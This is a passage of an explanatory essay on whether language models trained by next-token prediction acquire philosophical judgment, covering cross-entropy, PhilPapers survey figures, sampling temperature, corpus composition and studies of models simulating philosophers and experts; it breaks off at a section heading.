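# Whether language models inherit philosophical judgment by imitating the written corpus

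## What a language model learns when philosophers disagree

A language model is a computer program that, given the opening of a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, appends it and repeats the process to produce a sentence or an essay. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers start with a model that assigns arbitrary probabilities and adjust it until its predictions fit a very large collection of human writing. The collection includes philosophy at every level, from journal articles and monographs to encyclopaedia entries, student essays and arguments on internet forums.

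Philosophy is an awkward subject to learn by imitation because philosophers disagree about most of its central questions, in some cases after two thousand years of argument, and they have no experiments or game results to settle who is right. Someone who learns chess by copying grandmasters is at least copying people who won, but it is less obvious what someone gets by copying philosophers. That depends first on what the copying consists of.

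### Prediction as imitation

After the words "The food was", a language model might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). Pretraining compares those probabilities with the word the author wrote. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection of text, which is called the cross-entropy.

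Suppose that, after a given context, continuation *k* follows in a proportion pₖ of cases, while the model gives it probability qₖ. The average penalty is then

L(q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

which one can rewrite as

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy, H(p), measures how varied the text is, and no model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree exactly. The sum of the two terms is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of its text, giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency after that context in the collection. Real models only approach this optimum, because their data and size are limited and training does not find the best parameters.

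*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the same objective as a system of rewards, which makes it easier to see what happens to minority opinions. The token that the author wrote receives a reward of 1/q, where q is the probability the model gave it, and every other token receives nothing. If continuation *k* appears in a proportion pₖ of cases, its average reward is pₖ/qₖ. Training raises the continuation's probability when this ratio is above one and lowers it when the ratio is below one. A view that the model gives too little probability therefore receives a large reward each time an author defends it, and the adjustment stops only when the view's probability matches the proportion of cases in which it appears.

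This makes pretraining a form of imitation learning, which means learning to act from records of what experts did. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define it as learning from demonstrations alone, without observing any reward. They also stress that the expert may be anyone, since the definition doesn't assume that the expert acts well. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat next-token prediction as a special case, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

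The theory comes with a guarantee that bears on philosophy. Imagine any way of scoring finished texts between 0 and 1, even one that nobody can compute, such as the mark an ideal judge of arguments would give. If the true distribution of the text is among those that the model can represent, then

average score of the model's texts ≥ average score of the source texts − D

where D is a distance between the two distributions. With high probability D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, for n training texts, |Π| candidate models and a chance δ that the bound fails, so the gap shrinks as the text grows. The promise is a modest one. It ties the imitator to the average of what it copied, and because the distance is symmetrical it works as a ceiling as much as a floor. A perfect copy of the philosophical literature, sampled at random, would argue exactly as well on average as the literature does. (Other ways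 of drawing answers from the same model can do better under conditions that belong to a later section.) Where the model cannot represent the source, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the guarantee fails and that errors can grow with the length of the text, an unwelcome result for a subject that works by long arguments.

### How far philosophers disagree

The most complete survey of professional philosophers' opinions is from 2020, when PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, received 1,785 completed responses. This section uses three of the survey's questions.

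One question was which family of ethical theory is right. Deontologists hold that duties limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, consequentialists hold that only results count, and virtue ethicists hold that good character comes first. On free will, compatibilists think that people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, think that people are free but could not be if that were so. A third group denies free will altogether. The last question was Newcomb's problem. You may take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

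The shares below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

| Question | Answer | Endorsed it and no other | Endorsed it, alone or with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics (1,741 respondents) | Deontology | 19.70% | 32.05% |
| | Consequentialism | 21.42% | 30.56% |
| | Virtue ethics | 25.04% | 36.99% |
| | Other | 33.83% | |
| Free will (1,758) | Compatibilism | 57.68% | 59.16% |
| | Libertarianism | 18.20% | 18.83% |
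| | No free will | 10.58% | 11.21% |
| | Other | 13.54% | |
| Newcomb's problem (1,071) | One box | 30.72% | 31.19% |
| | Two boxes | 38.47% | 39.03% |
| | Other | 30.81% | |

"Endorsed" covers respondents who accept a view and those who only lean toward it. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. On Newcomb's problem, that was 714 people, two in five of all respondents. If they are included, two-boxers still outnumber one-boxers but make up about 23% of the sample.

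"Other" also groups together several kinds of answer. PhilPapers breaks the category down for a different question, whether moral judgments motivate people by themselves: 11.69% of respondents were undecided, 6.30% found the question too unclear to answer, 3.22% combined views, 1.82% held some alternative, 1.68% thought there was no fact of the matter, and the remaining 0.56% fitted none of these. So a good part of what looks like disagreement among philosophers is people declining to take a side. Presumably they publish papers saying so less often than philosophers who take a side publish papers defending it, and so leave less of a trace in a model's training text.

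### Three ways of reading one answer

If a model's only text on normative ethics came from the survey's respondents, each writing the same amount and stating their own answer plainly, pretraining would push its probabilities towards the exclusive shares in the table. A model that matched the four shares would have an average cross-entropy penalty of 1.363, slightly lower than the 1.386 for one that spread its probability evenly over the four answers. A model that put 97% on virtue ethics and 1% on each of the others would have a much higher penalty of 3.46.

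One way to get a single answer from the model's distribution is to sample, which means picking an answer at random in proportion to its probability. Out of a hundred replies, about twenty will favour deontology, twenty-one consequentialism, twenty-five virtue ethics, and the rest something else. Together the replies reproduce the split in the profession, but any single reply reveals almost nothing about it.

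A setting called temperature changes the odds. At temperature T each probability becomes proportional to its old value raised to the power 1/T, so a low temperature favours whatever was already ahead. Leave "Other" aside for a moment and look only at the three schools:

| Temperature | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 31% | 43% |
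| 0.1 | 7% | 16% | 77% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature zero the model answers "virtue ethics" every time. A lead of 3.6 points among philosophers has become unanimity, and someone who saw only the output could easily take it for conviction. (In practice the setting acts on one token at a time, so the most probable first word can occasionally lead away from the most probable whole answer.)

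Virtue ethics remains the most popular view when "Other" is included, provided that one counts actual opinions and does not treat "Other" as one of them. The inclusive shares of the three schools exceed the exclusive ones by 33.44 points in total. If each respondent who combined schools endorsed two or all three of them, such respondents make up between 11% and 17% of the sample, which leaves 17% to 23% for everyone else in "Other". Both groups are smaller than the 25.04% who chose virtue ethics alone. A model that had learned "Other" as a single label would return that label instead, because the two groups together are larger than the virtue ethics group.

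The remaining option is to take a mean, but in this example the mean is closest to whichever school the numbering happens to put in the middle. If we number the schools in the table's order, from deontology as 1 to virtue ethics as 3, the average over their adherents is 2.08, which is closest to consequentialism. Putting virtue ethics or deontology in the middle makes the average closest to that school instead.

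Even on a better scale, an average can describe a population well and may still match nobody in it. One measure PhilPapers uses to compare its 2009 and 2020 results gives each respondent 100 points for accepting a view, 75 for leaning toward it, 50 for a neutral answer, 25 for leaning toward another view and 0 for rejecting it, and then averages the points. If every adherent of one school fully accepted it and rejected the others, virtue ethics would average about 38 among adherents of the three schools, a score no individual respondent could have.

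Pretraining fits a model to how often each answer appears in the text, rather than to the mean of those answers. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out that cross-entropy does not treat one wrong token as nearer to the truth than another. A penalty based on squared distance would reward a forecast halfway between two camps. Under cross-entropy, a halfway answer is rewarded only according to its own frequency in the text, and not at all if no author wrote it. Models do learn compromise positions in this way, since some philosophers defend them in writing.

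### Whose writing counts

The imaginary model had equal amounts of text from every philosopher. Real collections are nothing like that. If author *a* contributes a share wₐ of the text that fits a given context, and would continue it with answer *k* with probability pₐ(k), then the distribution that pretraining aims at is the mixture

p(k) = Σ wₐ pₐ(k).

The weights measure the quantity of text, not how many people hold a view, how good those people are or how carefully they argued. A philosopher who defends a thesis in twenty papers counts roughly twenty times as much as a colleague who defended the opposite in one. The weights also depend on context. For example, a passage full of Kantian vocabulary shifts them towards the authors most likely to have written it.

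Professional philosophy is a very small part of the written corpus. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection of 825 GiB of English text, in which open-access papers from the PhilPapers database make up 0.38% of the training mix. Filtered web pages make up 18.11%, a set of pirated and other books 12.07%, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up 10.01%, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites 5.13%. The share is even smaller by number of documents. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 33,990 from PhilPapers out of 211,043,181, or about one in 6,200. A newer collection of openly licensed material, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), has 27,518 philosophy papers in the training part of its academic subset, compared with 2,435,244 in medicine.

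These figures understate the philosophy in such collections, since books and encyclopaedias also contain a good deal of it. Curators also give some sources more weight than others. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they thought better, so a model is trained on the PhilPapers papers twice and Wikipedia three times for each pass over the filtered web pages. But they repeated whole sources, so a weak paper in PhilPapers gains as much weight as a strong one. We also can't tell from the shares who writes most about any given problem, which is what the mixture depends on.

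The effect can be large enough to reverse an answer. Imagine that professional philosophers wrote a tenth of all text on Newcomb's problem, divided as they were in the survey, and that the rest came from forums where, to use invented figures, 60% of the writing favoured one box and 30% favoured two. Overall, 57% of the text would then favour one box and 31% would favour two. A model at temperature zero would always answer one box, although the largest group of philosophers favoured two.

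Philosophers also spend much of their time stating views they reject, often more carefully than those views' defenders do. A refutation of consequentialism, for example, adds many sentences in which consequentialism sounds reasonable. So even if the survey's respondents had written every text in a collection, views might not appear there in the same proportions as in the survey.

### Positions, judgment and feedback

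Everything counted so far is a position, meaning a view that someone holds, such as two-boxing or compatibilism. Philosophical judgment is the ability to tell better arguments from worse ones and to weigh them, whatever position results. Lecturers routinely give top marks to essays that defend conclusions they think are false, and send back papers that argue badly for views they share. A person might also hold the correct theory of free will because a friend does, without weighing the arguments.

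A model's positions are poor evidence about its judgment. A model may endorse virtue ethics consistently only because that view is slightly more common in its training text than any rival and the model is run at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable next word. A model that splits its answers among the schools might still notice that an argument uses "free" in two senses, which a model that settles on one school might miss. The written record also contains judgment, in objections, replies, referees' complaints and retractions. To predict the next paragraph of an objection, a model has to pick out the step that the objector will attack. A central question in the dispute is whether this requires seeing that the step is weak or only knowing which steps philosophers tend to attack.

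In some fields, outcomes help show whether a judgment was good. Chess, programming and much of mathematics are feedback-rich fields, where a game is lost, a program fails or a proof does not check. Foster and colleagues could measure how far their imitators fell short of the expert because their test environments, a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, produce scores. Most of philosophy lacks such feedback, although anyone can check a derivation in formal logic. Even where there is an outcome, it may not settle the question. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer by the terms of the story. Two-boxers grant this but deny that it shows one-boxing to be rational, so the disagreement is partly about whether the money counts as evidence.

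Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant. Developers then apply post-training, which usually begins by training the model to imitate a smaller set of answers chosen to show the desired behaviour. Preference training rewards answers that human or AI raters prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, which suits mathematics and code but not most philosophy. *Diversity or Precision?* explains that reinforcement learning often penalises bad answers directly, whereas cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, lowers the probability of alternatives only because all the probabilities must add up to one. A commercial chatbot's answer to a philosophical question reflects the combined effect of all these stages.

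One view is that a model trained on philosophers who disagree learns every school and can argue for any of them when the context calls for it, without holding a position of its own. Another is that the model averages their positions into a single one, which it gives to whoever asks. A more ambitious claim is that imitating many fallible authors gives the model a latent skill greater than any one of them has, so that it may judge arguments better than the people it copied. Sceptics reply that the model learns how philosophy reads, including its distinctions, concessions and tone, but not how to tell a good argument from a bad one.

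## The view that the model learns every school and can speak for each

Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A utilitarian would tell the lie, and Hume would start from how people feel about it. A model predicting the next paragraph of an essay on the case will do better if it can work out from the vocabulary, references and tone what sort of author is writing, and continue as that author would, than if it predicts the same continuation for all three. Training for prediction therefore pushes a model to learn many philosophers separately, but not to side with any of them.

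*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) claims that the weights of every current model (the numbers that training adjusts) encode a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, from every school and period, including popular articles and commentary. The claim to cover every school is somewhat too broad, since philosophy is a small part of the collections described above and one of them, the Pile, is in English. A model has had little practice at predicting text from a school that left few writings. For the well-documented schools, though, the argument is strong, and a small example shows how the mechanism works.

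### Working out who is writing

In the mixture described earlier, each author's weight depends on the context. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If author *a* starts with a share wₐ of the text, and would write the passage so far, *c*, with probability pₐ(c), then

p(a | c) ∝ wₐ pₐ(c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented figures, that Kantians write 10% of the text on some question and utilitarians 90%, and that the passage contains a phrase that is fifty times as common in Kantian writing. The odds that the author is a Kantian go from 1:9 to 50:9, or about 85%. Another phrase as telling as that one takes the probability above 99%.

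Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried this on an imaginary encyclopaedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believes the statements in a set A, another believes those in a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single author and doesn't name the author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them.

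Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-believer and 33% with a B-believer, while 36% could only have come from someone who believed everything. Andreas also used a simple classifier to identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token. It was correct for 98% of new articles, although nothing in the network's training had mentioned authors.

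That is probably close to the best possible score. If each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, someone who believes everything will begin one article in sixteen with five statements from the same set. Even a perfect reader will then mistake that author for someone who believes only that set. Authors who believe everything write a third of the encyclopaedia, so a perfect reader misjudges one article in 48 and scores 97.9%.

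Andreas could also steer the network by setting its starting state. When he set it to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote as an A-believer 89% of the time and as a believer in everything the rest of the time. He concludes that when a model is trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. He attributes beliefs instead to the authors it is modelling in a particular context.

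For real text, which is messier, Andreas cites a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, whose writers contradict one another constantly, as philosophers do. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and the researchers could change the tone of the reviews it generated by fixing that unit's value. But the difference between liking and disliking a product is much cruder than the difference between Kant and Hume, and models sometimes fail to write as one consistent author at all. Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. In the model's continuation, she had always made it for them as a child.

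### Many characters and no opinions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a model's conversation as role-play, closer to improvised theatre than to acting from a script. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that has agreed to "think of an object" only produces answers that fit the answers before them. If the other player gives up, the model names an object, and if the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different one that fits just as well. (A hidden note of the object would solve the problem, as they point out.)

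On this account, a base model would treat a question about free will in much the same way. It might begin answering as a compatibilist and remain one, because its earlier sentences are now part of the context it has to continue. If started again, it might answer as an equally consistent libertarian. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples from it. A character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

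Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven openly available models before and after post-training. Using five collections of conversations, they measured how much probability each model gave to what a real person said next. The base models, which had no post-training, gave human replies about the same probability as text they had generated themselves, as one would expect if they had learned the spread of human speakers. The post-trained versions gave their own text a much higher probability than human replies. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims at one consistent voice and so weakens a model's ability to take on whatever personality the context suggests. The conversations came from Reddit, chatbot logs and practical tasks, so the study did not test how well a base model follows a philosopher.

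### The Dennett experiment

The best-known attempt to answer this question is by Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*. Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will, gave them his digitally available philosophical writings. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of these, 15 books and 269 articles, continuing its training on this smaller body of text. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, on subjects such as God, the self and animal suffering. The model's prompt was only an interviewer's question followed by Dennett's name.

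The researchers kept four machine answers to each question without selecting for quality. They discarded answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's, one that described him in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They discarded at most two answers for most questions, but one question took 22 attempts. Participants saw Dennett's answer and the four machine answers in random order and guessed which was his, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say. Ordinary participants, recruited online, answered five questions each instead of ten and rated resemblance to "a real human philosopher" instead.

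| Group | People | Picked Dennett's answer | Mean rating, Dennett | Mean rating, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The ordinary participants' score did not differ significantly from chance. The experts scored 51%, while Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected them to reach at least 80%. If the experts guessed blindly whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's answer, they recognised it less than four times in ten.

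One good imitation among the four machine answers was enough to draw a vote, which made mistakes easier. The experts also rated all the machine answers, and their average rating was nearer to "a little like what Dennett might say" than to "somewhat like". So the model could often produce one convincing imitation in four attempts, but its typical answer was much less convincing.

The experts did worst on the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts chose his answer, while eleven chose a machine answer that said some existing robots already have beliefs and cited work at MIT. Some of Dennett's early writing invites a liberal attitude to machine belief, and he later told the researchers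 that he wished he had added a sentence about the limited agency of chess computers. Schwitzgebel (2025) later wrote in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the model arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did on one of the questions.

When asked whether animals suffer, the model once produced the answer that chimpanzees very probably can't, and that talk of treating animals well is like talk of treating a stone well. The experts gave this an average rating of 1.20. Yet Schwitzgebel and colleagues thought that each of the forty machine answers could have come from some philosopher. Giving another philosopher's view instead of Dennett's is the kind of error to expect from a mixture of authors in which Dennett has most of the weight but others still have some.

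Copying doesn't explain the successes. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked for runs of six or more words that the answers shared with the training text and found 21, nearly all of them book titles or stock phrases like "of course it begs the question". But the answers were short, at most 146 words, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. They assume that experts would have identified the model reliably in a real conversation. GPT-3 is also very old for a language model. A current model would presumably do better on paragraphs of this length, so a useful repeat would need longer answers and follow-up questions.

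### Simulated experts in newer studies

Most people who ask a model to speak as an expert give it a short description of the expert, whereas Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave their model nearly a lifetime of the expert's work. A group simulated from short descriptions can match the average views of the real group, as *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) found for philosophers of science, but matching individuals is harder.

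Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. They then had six models answer the same questionnaire as if they were each of those people, based on details such as role, industry and size of organisation. Each model did this ten times per person, which gave 60 simulated questionnaires per model. The real experts disagreed widely with one another. The models' answers had little in common with theirs, and in most comparisons the overall similarity score was zero. The models also rarely agreed with each other, even when simulating the same six people. The simulated experts tended to give moderate answers that sounded like general best practice.

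Whole populations came out better on one measure and badly on another. Each model simulated the 20 practitioners in an earlier study of security alarms, and the overall shape of the answers was close to the real one. The fit was poor for most models under the chi-square divergence,

χ² = Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² / hᵢ

where mᵢ is the model's share for option *i* and hᵢ the human share. Dividing by the human share makes errors about rare answers expensive. A model that gives 5% to an option that 1% of people chose pays 0.16, while one that gives 54% to an option that half of them chose pays 0.0032, although both are four points out. Giarimpampa and colleagues report that the models gave rare options too much weight. A simulated philosophy department with the same fault would have too many members who hold fringe views. The simulated populations also stayed much the same when the researchers asked for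 survey years from 2017 to 2025, and did not follow the changes in what practitioners reported.

Six people are a small sample, and several of the models were old or small (GPT-4, and a version of Llama with three billion parameters). Much of the questionnaire also concerned facts about the respondent's workplace, such as how far it had automated its work. A model can't infer such facts from a job description, but it can infer a lot about what someone thinks of promises from the label "Kantian". The label still leaves a lot open, since Kantians disagree about lying, punishment and animals. Kang and colleagues point out that a handful of traits fits a great many people. Two runs from the same description may therefore fill in the gaps differently without either being mistaken.

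In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested how much persona description is useful. He put 100 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, eight of them classed as philosophical, to seven chat models in March and April 2026. He compared 19 arrangements. In some, the model answered as a plain assistant. In others, it took on up to twenty personas, described in anything from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. The model answered once, gave a three-round interview or joined a group discussion. Another model then extracted every opinion from the answers, and Yao measured how far apart in meaning the opinions were on average.

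The single sentence produced most of the increase in the spread of opinion. It widened the spread on every model, for at least 81% of questions if there were no ties. Then adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced the spread on three of the models. Telling the assistant to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and neither did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0.

Raising a chat model's sampling temperature hardly widens the range of its opinions, but naming a speaker does. This supports the idea that the views in an answer depend on whom the model is writing as. It also complicates the picture from the survey of philosophers, in which sampling from a base model would bring out all the schools in turn, because a chat model won't move through the schools unless someone asks it to. Yao measured only variety and did not check whether a simulated schoolteacher thinks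 what schoolteachers think. He warns that his measure could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions.

### Speaking for a school and judging between schools

Suppose a model could speak for every school perfectly. It could write Hume's assessment of an argument by Kant, and Kant's reply, but the judgments in them about which steps are weak would be Hume's and Kant's. Someone who wanted to know which philosopher was right could ask the model for an impartial referee's view, but it would then imitate the people who have written in that role, and those people had schools of their own.

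Andreas's encyclopaedia is a small example of the problem. A third of its authors contradict themselves, and the network learned to write like them as readily as like the consistent ones. It was trained to predict what both kinds wrote, and nothing in that training marked either kind as better. Yet its internal state separated the confused authors from the others with near-perfect accuracy, so it had the information needed to judge consistency.

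So the choice has to come from somewhere else. A user can make it by naming a persona, and a developer can make it by building a default assistant. If nobody chooses, the answer tends to depend on how the question is worded. Schwitzgebel and colleagues deny that their model has Dennett's opinions. They imagine philosophers using such models as a source of ideas, generating many answers and keeping the interesting ones, so the philosophers would supply the judgment. Kang and colleagues automate a similar process in what they call a tandem model, where a base model proposes several replies and a post-trained model picks one without rewriting it. The combination gave their best overall results, but the post-trained model picked the reply that best fitted the conversation, and such a reply can still contain a bad argument.

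Some philosophers would question whether the personas lack opinions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses whether simulated characters have beliefs, and argues against Jonathan Birch, who regards the characters as projections in the user's mind. The answer determines whether a simulated Kantian holds a position or only voices one, but it has much less bearing on judgment. Chess programs choose excellent moves, even though it is far from clear, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues say, that they have beliefs about chess.

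A defender of the view can better reply that laying out every side well is itself a philosophical skill. Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator "contains multitudes" and can do at least as much as all its characters together. A person who could state the best case for each school, and the strongest objection to it, would be a valuable colleague even if they never took a side. Doing this well also involves philosophical judgment. To give the best Kantian argument, one has to compare Kantian arguments and reject the weaker ones, and anyone surveying a debate has to decide which replies deserve an answer.

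The reply succeeds if the model selects the best arguments. Imitation alone gives reason to expect only a typical Kantian argument, and most published arguments for any school are not its best. Prompting the model to write as a leading Kantian should make its output more like the work of admired Kantians, but the selection then depends on the profession's opinion of who argues well.

Breadth is easier to check than quality, and Yao's results give some reason to doubt that an assistant sets out every side unprompted. Twenty answers from the plain assistant contained an average of 338 opinions per question, compared with 204 from the twenty personas with full biographies. But when Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, the personas' opinions fell into 13% to 61% more distinct kinds, a significant difference on six of the seven models.

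## The view that the model ends up with one averaged position

Chatbots often give the same sort of answer to any philosophical question, moderate in tone and fair to everyone. One explanation is that imitating thousands of authors who disagree leaves a model with something like their average. But "average" can describe three different patterns of answers, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

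Suppose that 60% of philosophers of science think electrons exist independently of our theories and 40% deny it. A model asked to rate the claim a hundred times on a scale from 0 to 100 might give a middling score such as 55 every time, which few of the philosophers would give. It might instead give the majority view at full strength every time, leaving out the minority view. Or it might survey the arguments on both sides without reaching a verdict. In all three cases the hundred answers would vary much less than the philosophers' own, so a study that measures only the spread of answers can detect averaging but can't show which kind it is.

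Philosophers themselves have complained that models survey positions without reaching a verdict. Those interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) found the models neutral and detached, and one called them boring. They also said that when they raised a problem with an answer, the model avoided it. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared how models and human readers answered the same questions about court opinions and dissents. For most models, the most common mismatch was an answer of "Unknown/Hard to Say" where a reader had picked a side.

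There is also some evidence that models adopt the majority's view. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with various statements and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time, as they would if the models reported majority opinion as their own. But a sensible person's answers would often match too, because most people are right about most matters of common sense. A subject on which informed people disagree would be a better test.

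### A questionnaire on scientific realism

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can see, while instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction. Henne and colleagues surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science on this dispute, asking them to rate 30 statements from 0 (entirely mistaken) to 100 (perfectly correct). In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a language model answer the same questionnaire in the role of each of the 535 people.

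The prompt for a physicist included whether the work was theoretical or experimental, whether it was basic or applied, the field, and the years since starting a PhD. The prompt for a philosopher included the philosopher's declared position in the debate. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used GPT-3.5-turbo because they wanted a model that predated the survey's publication and so couldn't have memorised the results, but OpenAI first released it in March 2023, so it is now more than three and a half years old.

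The mean answers of people and personas were close, differing across the 30 statements by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the gap was only 0.3 points on "Electrons exist", but it reached 24.6 on a statement that general relativity is a tool for prediction and does not reveal an underlying order of nature.

However, a model could match the human averages exactly by giving every persona the average answer, so the spread of answers is more informative. The personas' answers varied much less than the humans' did. Their standard deviation on a statement was lower by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers.

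The distributions also had different shapes. Physicists' answers to some statements, such as whether true theories are the most important goal of physics, were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. On about twice as many statements, their answers clustered towards one end. The personas' answers formed a single hump in both cases. Middling scores would be expected to produce this pattern, since a hump near the centre can have the same mean as a flat distribution while leaving out strong opinions.

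Differences between groups also shrank. On a scale from strict instrumentalism at 0 to strict realism at 100, human physicists scored 4.3 points above human philosophers, while simulated physicists scored only 2.3 points above simulated philosophers. Both simulated groups were also less realist than their human counterparts, the physicists by 7.7 points and the philosophers by 5.6. If the human averages were above 50, as the distribution of answers suggests, this shift was also towards the middle.

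### Why a fence-sitter gets full marks for coherence

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also report that the personas' views were more coherent than the humans', by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. They add, as a provocation, that machines might count as the better philosophers if coherence is the measure of a strong position. The result depends on how they define coherence:

κ = 50 − average σ

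where σ is the standard deviation of one respondent's answers to 22 statements, of which 14 favour realism and 8 oppose it. The number 50 is the largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers to the opposing statements have to be reversed first, so that 20 becomes 80. The printed formula shows only a minus sign in front of them, but the stated limits make sense only with reversal.

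Someone who answers 50 to everything still has 50 everywhere after reversal, so the standard deviation is zero and the coherence score is 50, the maximum. The table gives the scores for this and some other ways of answering.

| Way of answering the 22 statements | σ | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to every realist statement, 0 to every opposing one | 0 | 50 |
| 50 to everything | 0 | 50 |
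| As in the top row for half of each group, but 60 and 40 for the rest | 20 | 30 |
| Numbers picked at random | about 29 | about 21 |
| 100 to everything, contradictions included | 48 | 2 |

The score detects respondents who agree with both sides, but it can't distinguish a committed realist from someone with no opinion. It also penalises people who are realists about some things and not others, as many philosophers of science are. Entity realists, for example, believe in electrons but are sceptical about the equations that describe them. Since the personas' answers were closer to the middle than the humans', some of their extra coherence may just be moderation. Counting how often a respondent agrees with both a statement and its opposite would be a fairer measure, because answering 50 would earn no credit.

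The mean gap for physicists was 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, so newer models came no closer to the human averages. However, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera report only the mean gap for these two models. Their findings on spread and coherence come from GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Simulating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, looked for the same narrowing across philosophy as a whole and with better models. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, an online directory, and their 5,281 answers to 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey. They then told each model each philosopher's institution, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and had it answer the questions as that person. The seven models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B,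 Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a version of Llama that they had trained further.

They coded answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25. The average variance within a question was 0.062 for the human philosophers and ranged from 0.026 (GPT-5.1) to 0.043 (Claude) for the models. These correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.25, or one step on the scale, for the humans and 0.16 to 0.21 for the models.

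The models' answers lost variety in different ways. Mistral gave "agnostic", a middling score, as 54% of its answers. Over half of Qwen's answers were "lean toward". Claude kept the most variety overall but gave all its philosophers the same answer on ten questions, including one on whether the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life needs explaining by design or something else.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the narrowing. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature zero, which hides minority answers, and they leave measuring how much variety sampling would restore to later work. The human philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, and Shi and Haupt suppose these were mostly questions the philosophers had thought about in depth. Philosophers with considered views on a question probably answer "accept" or "reject" more often than those who skipped it would have.

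### One view for each specialism

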